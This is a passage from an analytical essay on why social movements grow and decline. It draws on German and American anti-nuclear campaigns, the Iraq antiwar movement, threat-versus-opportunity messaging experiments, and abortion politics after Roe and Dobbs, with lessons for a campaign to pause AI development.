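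Germany's Green Party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national government in 1998 as the Social Democrats' junior partner. A 2002 law banned new nuclear plants and limited the existing ones to an average life of about 32 years. Protest declined, as it often does after a win, although some people still protested against the nuclear waste trains at Gorleben. The danger remained, because the law let most of the plants run for years before closing.

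In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Tens of thousands demonstrated in Berlin that September, and tens of thousands more gathered at Gorleben in November. The thermostatic model would predict this, because policy had visibly moved away from what many people wanted. The 2002 law had also given opponents a fixed promise, with dates, that they could accuse the government of breaking.

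But the protests didn't stop the extension, which parliament passed in October 2010. Merkel suspended it only after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Later that month, demonstrations drew as many as 250,000 people. Eight reactors closed for good, and a new law set deadlines for the other nine, with the last to shut by the end of 2022. The last ones closed in April 2023, after a short delay during an energy crisis.

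An accident was not enough by itself to change policy, either. After Fukushima, most countries with nuclear power carried on much as before. Riester and Verclas (2012) contrast Germany with the United States, where the NRC licensed new reactors in early 2012 for the first time since 1978. Germany had a strong Green Party and an earlier nuclear exit law to return to, and a large anti-nuclear movement had remobilized there just months before the accident.

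Uekoetter (2012) cautions against giving either Fukushima or the protesters too much credit, because the German nuclear industry had been declining for more than three decades. German opponents therefore faced a weak industry, as American opponents did, but they used its weakness to win a phase-out law while they still had enough supporters and allies.

### The American revival

The American nuclear industry's first attempt at a comeback failed, and protesters had little to do with it. Companies began building four large reactors in Georgia and South Carolina in 2013. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the financial crisis had already flattened demand for electricity, and that fracking then made natural gas cheap. The projects ran billions of dollars over budget, and their builder, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project that year. The first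 Georgia reactor, Vogtle 3, started up in 2023. According to Global Energy Monitor's *US nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity*, the country would need 56 more reactors like Vogtle 3 for its operating nuclear capacity to match the capacity it had canceled.

The second attempt has much stronger support, because technology companies want a lot of steady power for data centers. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In January 2026, Meta announced deals with three nuclear companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, more than 5% of the country's existing nuclear capacity. In 2025, the NRC allowed the Palisades plant in Michigan, which shut in 2022, to return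 to operation.

Both parties have supported nuclear power. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which requires the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. In May 2025 President Donald Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, backed the Palisades restart with state money.

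Public opinion has also moved toward nuclear power. Gallup found in March 2025 that 61 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy, up from 44 percent in 2016 and one point below its record. Concern about climate change has divided environmentalists, some of whom now want to keep reactors open. Public opinion and conflict among elites, two of the conditions that Kolb found important, therefore favor the industry.

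Organized opposition to the restarts approved through 2025 was small and relied mostly on legal challenges. Beyond Nuclear and several Michigan groups asked for hearings on Palisades, and after a licensing board turned them down in March 2025, they sued in federal court. In California, Mothers for Peace, a San Luis Obispo group that has fought Diablo Canyon since 1973, challenged the state's decision to keep the plant open past 2025. These groups know the rules and the plants' histories well, but they drew far smaller crowds than the Seabrook protests. The contrast with the earlier movement is sharpest at Three Mile Island, where the 1979 accident had led many people to join it.

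The opponents' legal gains have also weakened. Wisconsin, West Virginia and Illinois are among the states that have repealed or relaxed their limits on new reactors. California's ban remains, but it applies only to new plants, so it could not close Diablo Canyon. Because reactor orders had stopped mainly for economic reasons, most opponents saw little need to fight for stronger laws while they could still draw large crowds. Campaigners for an AI pause could make the same mistake if a collapse in investment, or a shortage of chips or electricity, slowed AI development before any government had limited it.

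The restarts are also an easy test of local acceptance for the industry, because Palisades, Duane Arnold and Three Mile Island are in communities that lived beside a reactor for decades and lost jobs and tax revenue when it closed. New plants will need more sites, some in places that have never had a reactor. The movements at Wyhl and Seabrook began with local people who didn't want one nearby.

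## Opposition to the Iraq war after 2008: threat and opportunity as motives

The American antiwar movement of the 2000s lost most of its supporters while one of the wars it opposed was growing, whereas opponents of nuclear power lost their main target when utilities stopped ordering reactors. A march in January 2007 drew about 100,000 people. By late 2009 protests were drawing hundreds, even though the number of American troops in Afghanistan roughly doubled that year. By then the Democratic Party had won Congress and the presidency, and officials in Washington were more sympathetic to the activists than at any time since the wars began. The case is therefore a good test of whether people protest because they hope to gain something or because they fear losing something.

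### From 100,000 marchers to a few hundred

Between 2001 and 2006, at least six antiwar demonstrations drew more than 100,000 people, according to Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*. In November 2006, Democrats won control of the House and Senate for the first time since 1994, and news reports widely credited voters' anger about Iraq. On January 27, 2007, the country's largest antiwar coalition, United for Peace and Justice, held a rally on the National Mall to tell the new Congress to end the war, and the following Monday it sent 1,000 activists to lobby its members. In the *Introduction* to *Party in the Street* (2015), Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas describe the movement's leaders as trying to seize a political opportunity.

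That rally was the peak, and the largest rallies afterward shrank to thousands of people and then to hundreds. In December 2009, after Obama announced that he would send more soldiers to Afghanistan, organizers planned what they billed as the largest peace protest since the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Antiwar movement fighting burnout and awkwardness* reported that they expected 1,500 people.

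The organizations shrank too. United for Peace and Justice once had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million. By 2010 it had no headquarters, a budget of less than $100,000, and only volunteers. In *United for Peace & Justice Revamps Operations Into Network*, the coalition told its member groups that they would have to play a larger role and asked them to pay their dues.

### Who left

For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney, a political scientist, and Rojas, a sociologist, collected 5,398 surveys at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They asked people about their party, organizational memberships, reasons for coming, past political activity and views of the war. They also interviewed 40 antiwar leaders and observed smaller events such as vigils, lobbying days and planning meetings. Their later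 book drew on more than 10,000 surveys from 2004 to 2010.

The University of Michigan's summary of the study, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), describes how protest crowds changed during Obama's first year. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reports troop numbers for roughly the same months.

| | Start of 2009 | Late 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats among protesters | 37% | 19% |
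| Members of third parties among protesters | 16% | 34% |
| American troops in Afghanistan | 32,500 (December 2008) | 63,950 (September 2009) |

The Democratic share had been higher before that. It fell from about 50 percent to roughly 20 percent over the whole study, according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by Econlib (2011).

Heaney and Rojas argue that many Democrats had marched partly because they disliked the Republicans who were running the war. Among Democrats, hostility to the Republican Party made attending a rally more likely. When their party took power, many of them trusted Obama to deal with the wars and turned to other causes, above all health care reform, though they had not come to support the war. The Democrats' victory demobilized the movement even though it had not achieved the policy it wanted.

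However, the loss of Democrats can't by itself account for the whole collapse in attendance. Suppose a rally of 100,000 people was half Democratic. If Democrats then stayed away until they made up only a fifth of the crowd, and everyone else kept coming, 62,500 people would still attend. A rally of 500 people that is one-fifth Democratic has 100 Democrats and 400 others, which is 99.8 percent fewer Democrats and 99.2 percent fewer others than at the first rally. The comparison is rough because a national march and a small protest attract different people, but almost everyone left, including those who weren't Democrats.

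Heaney and Rojas explain this by arguing that a movement needs a critical mass. When Democrats withdrew, the largest and broadest coalition collapsed, and the remaining groups acted separately or in small, more radical coalitions. People who belonged to no party then had fewer big events to attend and less reason to think attending would matter. This explanation is plausible, but surveys of protesters can't show why other people stayed home.

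The movement also became more hostile to Obama, partly because the mix of people marching changed. As Tarrow observed, moderates tend to leave first. But the 2011 article, as quoted by Good Authority, found that views of Obama became more negative over time even after Heaney and Rojas adjusted for the changing mix of parties among protesters.

### Whether members or leaders left first

Heaney and Rojas think ordinary participants lost interest first. In 2007 and 2008, the major organizations still had money and staff from the movement's best years, and if anything they worked harder to get people to protest. Leaders' decisions mattered more in 2009 and 2010. MoveOn, an online group that had helped lead the movement, kept its antiwar positions but put its effort into health care.

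David Swanson, an antiwar organizer, disputes this sequence in ZNetwork's *its the blind partisanship*. He recalls the big drop in activity coming in 2007, when Democratic groups became more interested in the next presidential election. That March, Congress was considering a bill from the Democratic leadership that funded the war with some restrictions, while Representative Barbara Lee wanted to fund only a withdrawal. The group True Majority asked its members to choose between the two plans, and they preferred Lee's. MoveOn polled its members without mentioning Lee's plan.

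Swanson also remembers activists telling one another on conference calls in 2008 that people were too busy with the election, and in 2009 that it was too early to be seen protesting against Obama. He points out that nobody really tested either claim. Swanson took part in these disputes and had long criticized MoveOn, but his objection is fair. If leaders don't call a march because they expect a small crowd, the absence of marchers is little evidence of how many people would have come.

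### Fatigue, money and troop withdrawals

Many activists blamed exhaustion. Leslie Cagan, who founded United for Peace and Justice, said the last eight or nine of her about 45 years in antiwar work had been "totally intense", according to The Daily Beast's *anti war groups lose momentum*. Heaney and Rojas accept that burnout contributed, but argue that party loyalty also played a part, because Democrats were more likely than non-Democrats to reduce their participation.

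That reply is good but not conclusive, because Democrats may have been more casual participants on average, and casual participants probably tire of marching sooner whatever their party. Heaney and Rojas did find that people who identified strongly with social movements were more likely to keep protesting. A better argument against the exhaustion explanation is Swanson's observation, based on their book, that more activists moved to other issues than dropped out, since people who are too tired to protest against a war are usually too tired to campaign for health care as well.

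The financial crisis came too late to have started the decline. Rojas told skeptical readers in a 2015 blog post, *party in the streeet*, that the movement began to decline before the recession. The peak rally was in January 2007, and the recession began that December. In the summer of 2008, before the worst of the crisis, The Nation's *The Defunding of the Peace Movement* was already describing a shortage of antiwar money. It reported that Obama's finance committee was under more pressure to pay off Hillary Clinton's campaign debts than to fund messages about the war.

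The crisis probably made this shortage worse. In *Social Movements in a Polarized America* (2015), the last chapter of their book, Heaney and Rojas list scarce funding among the causes of decline, but say the losses came disproportionately from Democratic sources. The recession didn't prevent mass protest in general, however. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against Obama's agenda, grew during it. Some rich people funded the Tea Party generously, as Good Authority's *what happened to the antiwar movement* points out, perhaps because one of its central goals was to keep their taxes low.

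Troop withdrawals from Iraq are the most serious rival explanation, because the Iraq war had been the movement's main target. Violence there had declined by the end of 2008, and on November 17 of that year the Bush administration signed an agreement that let American forces operate in Iraq only until December 31, 2011. Protesters could reasonably conclude that the war was ending.

Still, the crowds had begun to shrink well before then. The combined number of American troops in the two wars peaked in fiscal year 2008, at a monthly average of 187,900, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Troop Levels in the Afghan and Iraq Wars, FY2001-FY2012*. So the decline started while deployments were still rising. The promise of withdrawal may have reassured people years before anyone could check whether the government had kept it.

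Obama also changed Iraq policy less than his supporters might have believed. He had campaigned on withdrawing within sixteen months but then largely followed Bush's timetable, according to *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads*, a post that quotes the book at length. His officials later discussed keeping about 15,000 troops in Iraq after 2011, but dropped the idea because Iraq would not exempt the troops from its courts.

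Obama had proposed sending at most about 15,000 more troops to Afghanistan, but he sent about 65,000, bringing the total to a peak of 100,000. During his first term, 1,530 American service members died there, compared with 630 in Bush's eight years. Some Democrats may have agreed with him, since he had campaigned for a larger effort in Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas found that Democratic activists were more likely than others to think he was managing both wars well. Among the general public, though, opposition to the Afghan war was increasing while antiwar groups were struggling to raise money and draw people to events.

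Party loyalty is therefore the best explanation for who left first, and for why the escalation of 2009 didn't bring Democrats back. Fatigue, lack of money and the prospect of withdrawal from Iraq probably explain much of the wider decline. It is harder to explain why people stayed away so long. Congress passed the health care law in March 2010, which freed many activists from the cause that had drawn them away, and that year was also the deadliest of the Afghan war for American troops. But few Democrats returned, and Reason's reviewer thinks Heaney and Rojas were too kind to them about this. By then, the coalition that could have invited them back had lost its staff.

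### What ties to a party cost and bring

A movement can't easily avoid this problem by keeping its distance from parties. Heaney and Rojas compared the antiwar movement with the Tea Party, which worked inside the Republican Party, and with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, which rejected both parties. Rejecting both parties greatly narrowed Occupy's support. The Tea Party was the most successful of the three, although it was never as large as the antiwar movement at its height.

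They concluded that working with the Democrats was still probably the antiwar movement's best strategy. They suggested it might have run more primary challenges against Democrats who supported the war, looked for donors who weren't also party donors, and explained to supporters before the election why they would still be needed afterwards. The last suggestion would cost the least, but nobody knows whether it works.

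Party loyalty has not always had such a strong effect. Protesters against the Vietnam War marched against Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat. Heaney and Rojas think the movement against the Iraq war depended more on party because Americans' views on war had become much more divided along party lines. A campaign for an AI pause would have some protection against this kind of decline if its supporters came from both parties, because no single election could satisfy most of them.

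### The case for threat

The antiwar movement shrank as its political opportunities improved. Tilly's view of threat would predict this if threat means what people believed about the government rather than what was happening in Afghanistan. Democrats felt much more threatened by Bush than by Obama, and conservatives felt the reverse. In 2010, Good Authority's *We'll be the checks and balances on this out-of-control, criminal government* described the Tea Party as a response to a perceived threat from Democratic policy.

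Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, built this idea into a theory of why people join interest groups. Olson had emphasized selective incentives, but Hansen let a person's calculation of whether to join vary with her needs, resources, information and sense of insecurity. His model predicts that people respond to a group's political goals in threatening times. He tested it on membership changes in the American Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders, and the data supported it.

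Membership totals don't show why any particular person joined, and most peace activists don't have incomes at stake as farmers and builders do. A threatened group may also recruit harder, so some of the growth could come from more people being asked. Hansen recognized that what the group does also matters, and ended by sketching a theory in which subsidies help explain how groups mobilize.

Environmental organizations are the best-known examples of groups that grew under a threat. The Sierra Club roughly doubled its membership during Reagan's first term, when he and his interior secretary, James Watt, were trying to loosen environmental rules. Environmental groups reported another rush of donors after Donald Trump's election in 2016. The largest surge of that period went to the American Civil Liberties Union, which received about $24 million in online donations over one weekend in January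 2017, after Trump restricted travel from several mostly Muslim countries. That was several times what it normally raised online in a year.

Such surges may not last. Abortion funds, which help patients pay for care, received a surge of donations after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Within two years, many reported a steep decline, even though the laws that had prompted the donations were still in force. An organization that hires permanent staff in the first few months of a surge could later be unable to pay them.

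Psychologists have two main reasons to expect threat to be the stronger motive. First, according to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk, people care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. Second, good news can encourage people to do less because they think others are already handling the problem. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it closely resembles Olson's free riding. Democrats who left the antiwar movement because they trusted Obama fit this pattern well.

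### The case for opportunity

People also need to believe that their effort can achieve something. The freeze campaign lost volunteers once its goal no longer looked close. The crowd in January 2007 came to press a Congress that seemed ready to listen. When Congress continued to fund the war, antiwar activists may have become discouraged and stopped coming. Heaney and Rojas list frustration at the lack of policy success as one cause of the decline.

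A frightening message can even discourage people from acting if it makes them feel powerless. Cruz Nichols, who studied how Latinos respond to threatening messages about immigration policy, argues that such messages sometimes immobilize people by leaving them feeling less equipped to respond. The surveys of high school students about nuclear war suggested the same.

Threat and opportunity can rise together, or one can rise as the other falls. Officials who alarm people may also make success look unlikely, while a good organizer will usually describe both a danger and a way to stop it. To compare the two motives fairly, researchers have to vary one at a time.

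### An experiment with 9,000 letters

Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, did this with real fundraising letters. They worked with the Ohio branch of the National Abortion and Reproductive Rights Action League (NARAL) while Bill Clinton was president. They randomly selected 9,000 women who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members from the six Franklin County zip codes with the most members. Each woman received one of three letters at random.

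The control letter described NARAL's work and past wins and asked for help. The other two letters added information about real bills in Congress. The threat letter said that powerful members of Congress were working to outlaw one abortion procedure, ban all abortions except when pregnancy threatened a woman's life, and stop women in the military from paying for abortions abroad with their own money. The opportunity letter said that powerful members of Congress were working to make abortion easier to obtain by ending "gag rules" on information about abortion, limits on insurance coverage, and laws that required waiting periods or parental consent.

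Every letter asked the reader to join NARAL with a contribution and to sign a postcard to Clinton, which the reader could return in the same envelope as the contribution. The post office sent back 1,322 letters, so about 7,678 reached someone.

| Letter | Letters delivered | Gave money | Signed the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
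| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations but not postcards, and that opportunity increased postcards but not donations. They suggest that people matched the action to the situation. A reader who expected a fight in Congress might want to fund an organization that could fight it. If Congress already seemed to be moving her way, she could encourage a friendly president to help.

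The numbers are too small to support much of this explanation. Only 27 people gave money, and the threat letter brought in one more donor than the opportunity letter, so the experiment gives almost no reason to prefer threat for raising money. The threat letter met the statistical cut-off for an effect on donations and the opportunity letter did not, but the cut-off was lenient. Miller and Krosnick counted an effect if a result that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance less than one time in ten. The effect of opportunity on postcards only just met the same standard.

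Even the control letter opened with a general threat, saying that a safe abortion was harder to get than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*. The experiment therefore tested whether adding specific threats to a general one raised more money. The threat and opportunity letters were both about half a page longer than the control letter and contained more specific arguments. Miller and Krosnick reply that if length or detail had increased donations, it should have helped the opportunity letter too. It may have, since the opportunity letter drew ten donors and the control letter six.

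The women who received the letters had not joined NARAL, though it had probably written to them many times before. Miller and Krosnick also think this made the effect of threat look smaller than it is. Their earlier work with two colleagues, on the environment and gun control, had found a clearer effect. People who believed that powerful officials were pushing policy in an unwanted direction were more likely to give money, especially if they had higher incomes or cared a lot about the issue. The experiment found no such difference by income, but it had only neighborhood averages.

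Later research hasn't settled whether negative information motivates people more than positive information. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson describe the evidence as mixed. Dozens of studies of negative campaign advertising have found effects ranging from lower to higher turnout, and recent field experiments on getting people to vote have found little difference between negative and positive messages.

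### Messages about catastrophic risks

NARAL's letters described particular bills, and readers could picture the women those bills would affect. Campaigners on catastrophic risks have a harder task because the harm is uncertain, most people have never experienced anything like it, and a successful policy would have no visible result. Findings from abortion or gun control campaigns may not apply to theirs.

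Climate change is closer to this kind of risk, and researchers have tested messages about it on a much larger scale. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven short exercises and messages proposed by experts, and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that funded tree planting. Frightening information about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share by about 12 percent, the largest effect in the study. The largest gains in belief and policy support were below 3 percent. None of the eleven increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

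Sharing a post takes almost no effort, unlike the tree task. An organizer who judged the frightening message by how widely people shared it would think it had succeeded, even though it didn't lead people to do any more work. The NARAL experiment can't show whether this pattern is common, because its effects on both the easier action and the more demanding one were so uncertain.

Experiments on AI have mostly measured opinion. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more whichever headlines they read. A coalition for a pause could therefore probably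 talk about extinction without losing people who care about jobs or misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether anyone would donate or attend a meeting, and people concerned about the environment and nuclear war have often done neither.

### Keeping people after the first response

All these experiments measured responses soon after a single message. A movement that has to defend a policy for years needs to know who will stay involved, and few researchers have followed people long enough to find out. Miller and Krosnick hypothesized that threat may help an organization recruit members but not keep them active, because people who receive repeated urgent warnings may grow tired of them or start to suspect that the organization is ineffective or manipulative. Their own experiment counted only the replies to one mailing, so it couldn't test this.

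A proper test would randomly assign people different recruitment messages, then record for several years whether those who joined donated again, came to meetings or answered a call to act. Ideally it would continue through an event that made the danger seem smaller, such as a friendly party's election win or a new law. A message that brought in fewer people at first could still be better if more of them stayed.

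Until someone runs such an experiment, the antiwar surveys are some of the more useful evidence on who stays. Activists who identified strongly with social movements were more likely to keep taking part, while Democrats tended to put their party ahead of the movement when the two conflicted. These are correlations, and strongly committed activists may differ from others in many other ways. But they suggest that organizers should pay attention to what newcomers do after they join, since someone who comes to see herself as part of the movement has a reason to stay that doesn't depend on who is president.

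## Abortion after Roe and after Dobbs: how winners and losers respond

Each side of the US abortion conflict has won a landmark Supreme Court ruling. *Roe v. Wade* made abortion legal throughout the country in 1973. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe* in June 2022 and let states ban abortion again. Because each side has both won and lost, the two rulings allow a test of the common hypothesis that a landmark victory relaxes the winners and rouses the losers, so the balance of effort shifts against the new policy.

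Olson's free rider problem and prospect theory give good reasons to expect that winners will relax and losers will organize, but either can happen without the other. Winners could relax without endangering the policy if the losers were too weak to attack it, and losers could organize against winners who had never relaxed.

### How opponents responded to Roe

Opponents of abortion built national organizations quickly. The National Right to Life Committee, which Catholic bishops had set up in the late 1960s, became independent in 1973, and the first March for Life took place in Washington on the first anniversary of Roe. These groups first asked Congress for a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, as Staggenborg recounts in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. They never came close to getting one. In 1983 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on an amendment that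 needed a two-thirds majority.

Abortion opponents had more success with smaller targets. In 1976 Congress passed the Hyde Amendment, which stops Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, from paying for most abortions. The amendment is part of a yearly spending bill, so it expires unless Congress renews it, as it has every year since. The Sheppard-Towner Act also depended on renewal, but it lapsed after eight years. The Hyde Amendment probably survived because its supporters stayed organized and the women who lost coverage were poor and had little influence in Congress.

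Other opponents worked in state legislatures or outside clinics. In the late 1980s a campaign called Operation Rescue blockaded clinics, and from 1993 a few extremists murdered doctors and clinic staff. A long effort to change the Supreme Court finally overturned *Roe*. That effort suffered a serious setback in 1987, when abortion-rights and civil rights groups persuaded the Senate to reject Robert Bork, a Reagan nominee who opposed abortion. Anthony Kennedy took the seat instead and in 1992 cast one of the five votes that preserved the core of *Roe*. Opponents waited another thirty years, until three justices appointed by Donald Trump gave them a majority.

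It is less clear that *Roe* created this opposition. An article in The American Prospect calls this a myth, because the states were not moving strongly toward legal abortion when the Court ruled. Only one had liberalized its law in the previous two years. Staggenborg notes that opponents were already mobilizing against state reforms, with help from the Catholic Church. In 1972 they defeated a legalization measure in Michigan by about three to two, and New York kept its liberal law only because the governor vetoed a repeal. *Roe* probably made the opposition larger and more national, and it gave people who disagreed about other things a single goal. But abortion-rights supporters would have faced determined opponents even if they had won in the legislatures.

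### Why the winners did not collapse

The abortion-rights movement found it harder to mobilize people after *Roe* in 1973. Before the ruling, it had weak organizations but many energetic activists, some of whom provided illegal abortions themselves. Afterwards, the opposing movement had much of the energy. Staggenborg concludes that a policy win may not help a movement mobilize.

However, the movement's organizations survived, and some became stronger. *The Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg 1995), a history first published in 1991, emphasizes professionalization, in which people make careers of running a movement organization, and formalization, in which the organization adopts written rules, a division of labor and regular procedures. The best example is NARAL, founded in 1969 as the National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws. After *Roe* it kept its initials and became the National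 Abortion Rights Action League.

A formal organization can keep going between crises because it doesn't depend on a few volunteers' enthusiasm. Its staff can send out renewal notices and follow a bill through several committees. Staggenborg found that becoming more formal helped NARAL maintain itself and use lobbying and lawsuits. But lobbying and lawsuits give ordinary supporters little to do. Local groups partly made up for this by escorting patients into clinics, and Operation Rescue's blockades led many new people to volunteer as escorts.

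The organizations also grew because their opponents kept giving people reasons to join. Facing South's *NARAL's New Way* reported in 1984 that NARAL's membership had grown as people who wanted to outlaw abortion became more strident. The largest increase came around *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* in 1989, when the Court upheld several Missouri restrictions and seemed to invite further challenges to *Roe*. Membership roughly doubled, to about 400,000. NARAL later claimed 2.5 million members, according to its profile on Vote Smart, a website about candidates and interest groups. Organizations count members differently, and some include anyone who has signed a petition, so the two totals aren't comparable. The rise around *Webster* is more informative because it happened quickly.

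Both sides understood how useful a threat was. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, the Court kept the right to abortion but allowed states to impose restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period. Each side had won something, but Staggenborg observes that both eagerly claimed to have lost.

*Roe* therefore supports the claim about losers better than the claim about winners. The winners lost some of their energy, but the losers' attacks restored much of it. In 2004, 31 years after *Roe*, more than a million people joined an abortion-rights march in Washington. By keeping its members and money, the movement delayed the overturning of *Roe*, most clearly by helping to defeat Bork's nomination, but it could not prevent it once a hostile president had three Supreme Court seats to fill.

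### Movements and countermovements

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argue more generally that an opposing movement is likely to appear when the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and the threatened people can find political allies. A movement that is winning should therefore expect more opposition.

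When two movements oppose each other, the one that loses in one venue tends to move to another where its chances are better, and the other has to follow. After *Roe*, opponents of abortion moved from the courts to Congress, then to state legislatures and clinic entrances, and eventually back to the courts. The American system has many such venues, and a win in one rarely settles the matter in the others, so conflicts can last for decades, with each side's gains helping the other recruit.

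Abortion-rights groups always had another bill or nomination to respond to, which helps explain why their movement lasted when the movement against nuclear power did not. Staggenborg adds that movements need victories as well as threats to keep going, and the 1987 defeat of Bork's nomination and later wins against state restrictions gave supporters some evidence that their work mattered.

### How voters responded to Dobbs

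*Dobbs* put abortion-rights supporters on the losing side and their opponents on the winning side. If the hypothesis is right, supporters should have become more active after June 2022 and opponents less active.

Within six weeks of *Dobbs*, voters in Kansas, a Republican state, voted 59 to 41 percent against an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. That November, Democrats held the Senate against expectations and only narrowly lost the House, which many observers credited to anger about *Dobbs*. By the end of 2026, there had been 21 statewide votes on abortion, counting each state once per year, and the abortion-rights side had won 17.

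| Year | Abortion-rights side won | Abortion-rights side lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | California, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Montana, Vermont | None |
| 2023 | Ohio | None |
| 2024 | Arizona, Colorado, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New York | Florida, Nebraska, South Dakota |
| 2026 | Missouri, Nevada, Virginia | Idaho |

Some of the losses were close. In Florida, 57 percent voted for abortion rights in 2024, but the state requires 60 percent.

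These campaigns took a lot of work. In Ohio, a coalition that included suburban white women, women of color, young women and LGBTQ people visited 200,000 homes to collect signatures and made more than 700,000 phone calls. Staggenborg thinks the coalition's success encouraged activists in other conservative states to try the same thing.

Missouri and Nevada are especially useful cases because supporters of abortion rights had to win twice. Missouri voters added abortion rights to their constitution in 2024, then in November 2026 rejected the Republican legislature's proposal to replace those rights with a ban on most abortions. Nevada's constitution can change only after two successful votes, and its abortion-rights amendment passed both. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026), Virginia also added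 a right to reproductive freedom to its constitution on the same day as Missouri's second vote. In Idaho, where nearly all abortions remain illegal, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gave $1 million to help defeat an abortion-rights measure. As in 1973, opponents of abortion could draw on a church that already had money and members.

The wins of 2026 came even though abortion had become less important to voters. Pew Research Center polls found that the share who called it "very important" to their vote fell from 56 percent before the 2022 midterm elections to 46 percent in October 2026, when 84 percent said the same of the economy (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). After the election, KFF's *Abortion Recedes as a Motivator for Democratic Voters* (2026) reported that abortion had played a smaller part in decisions to vote than in past elections.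 Environmental polls in the 1970s showed the same gap between what people favored and what they were thinking about.

Public opinion moved toward the losers. Elder (2026), in *4 Years After Roe Was Overturned, Public Opinion on Abortion Has Shifted*, describes growing support for abortion access as the laws became stricter, which is what the thermostatic model predicts. A ballot measure is an efficient way to use that support because people who have already come to vote only have to mark one more box. But most states, including Texas, don't let citizens put a constitutional amendment on the ballot themselves.

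### The fall in gifts to abortion funds

Donations fell much more than support at the polls did. *Four Years After Dobbs, Richmond's Abortion Funds Are Running Short* (Haffner, 2026) reports that the Richmond Reproductive Freedom Project, an abortion fund in Virginia, received more than 54,000 donations in 2022 but only 25,000 in 2025. It was on pace for roughly 40,000 in 2026, after what Haffner calls a hard fundraising push. This is only one fund, but the partial recovery suggests that some donors had not lost interest and just needed to hear from the fund again.

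Demand for the fund's help rose over the same period because Virginia is the only Southern state without a broad ban. The fund received more than 2,000 requests in 2025, far more than before *Dobbs*. Counted abortions in the state rose from about 17,000 in 2022 to more than 40,000 in 2025, but the figures come from different organizations and may not be fully comparable.

Funds in other places report similar trouble. Rinkunas (2026), in *'Toothpicks and Band-Aids' Can't Keep Abortion Clinics Open*, describes a survey that found funds had more clients and shrinking resources, while many clinics were losing money by giving patients discounts. At least 23 independent clinics and about 25 Planned Parenthood clinics that had offered abortions closed in 2025. Donor fatigue can't explain all of this, because Congress had barred Planned Parenthood from receiving Medicaid money for a year. Torres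 (2026), in *Planned Parenthood's Funding Ban Ended*, reports that payments had not resumed in every state by August 2026. The survey's organizers also raise money for clinics, so they have an interest in stressing the need for funding.

The hypothesis does not predict such a fall in donations, because donors to abortion funds were on the losing side. Losing evidently rouses people for a time, but they don't necessarily keep giving for as long as the loss lasts. Some may have given to ballot campaigns instead. Others may have thought the danger had receded, since the national number of abortions rose slightly after *Dobbs*, mostly because patients could get pills by mail. Despite that increase, people who need a clinic still face difficulties, particularly later in pregnancy.

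Opponents of *Roe* stayed mobilized for almost fifty years, and Staggenborg doubts whether abortion-rights supporters can do the same. Abortion funds also have to raise new money for each patient, whereas the campaign against *Roe* could wait for favorable elections and Supreme Court retirements.

### Did the anti-abortion movement lose energy?

*Dobbs* left opponents of abortion without the goal that had united them. At the March for Life in January 2023, participants disagreed about what to do next. Many wanted state bans, and others wanted to stop women from traveling to other states for abortions or getting abortion pills. Some liberal members of the movement saw a chance to campaign for more help for families.

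By 2026, several leaders of the anti-abortion movement sounded more like losers than winners. *States-Only Abortion Experiment 'a Failure'* (Buff, 2026) reports that the president of SBA Pro-Life America, one of the largest groups, called the plan to leave abortion to the states a failure. *The pro-life movement is in jeopardy. Can it pull through?* (Korkus, 2026) found many leaders warning that the cause was in serious trouble. Abortion pills are a large part of the reason. *A Stunning Shift in Public Opinion Post-Dobbs* (Reid, 2026) reports that pills have become the most common method of abortion and a successful way around the bans, which has frustrated many people in the movement.

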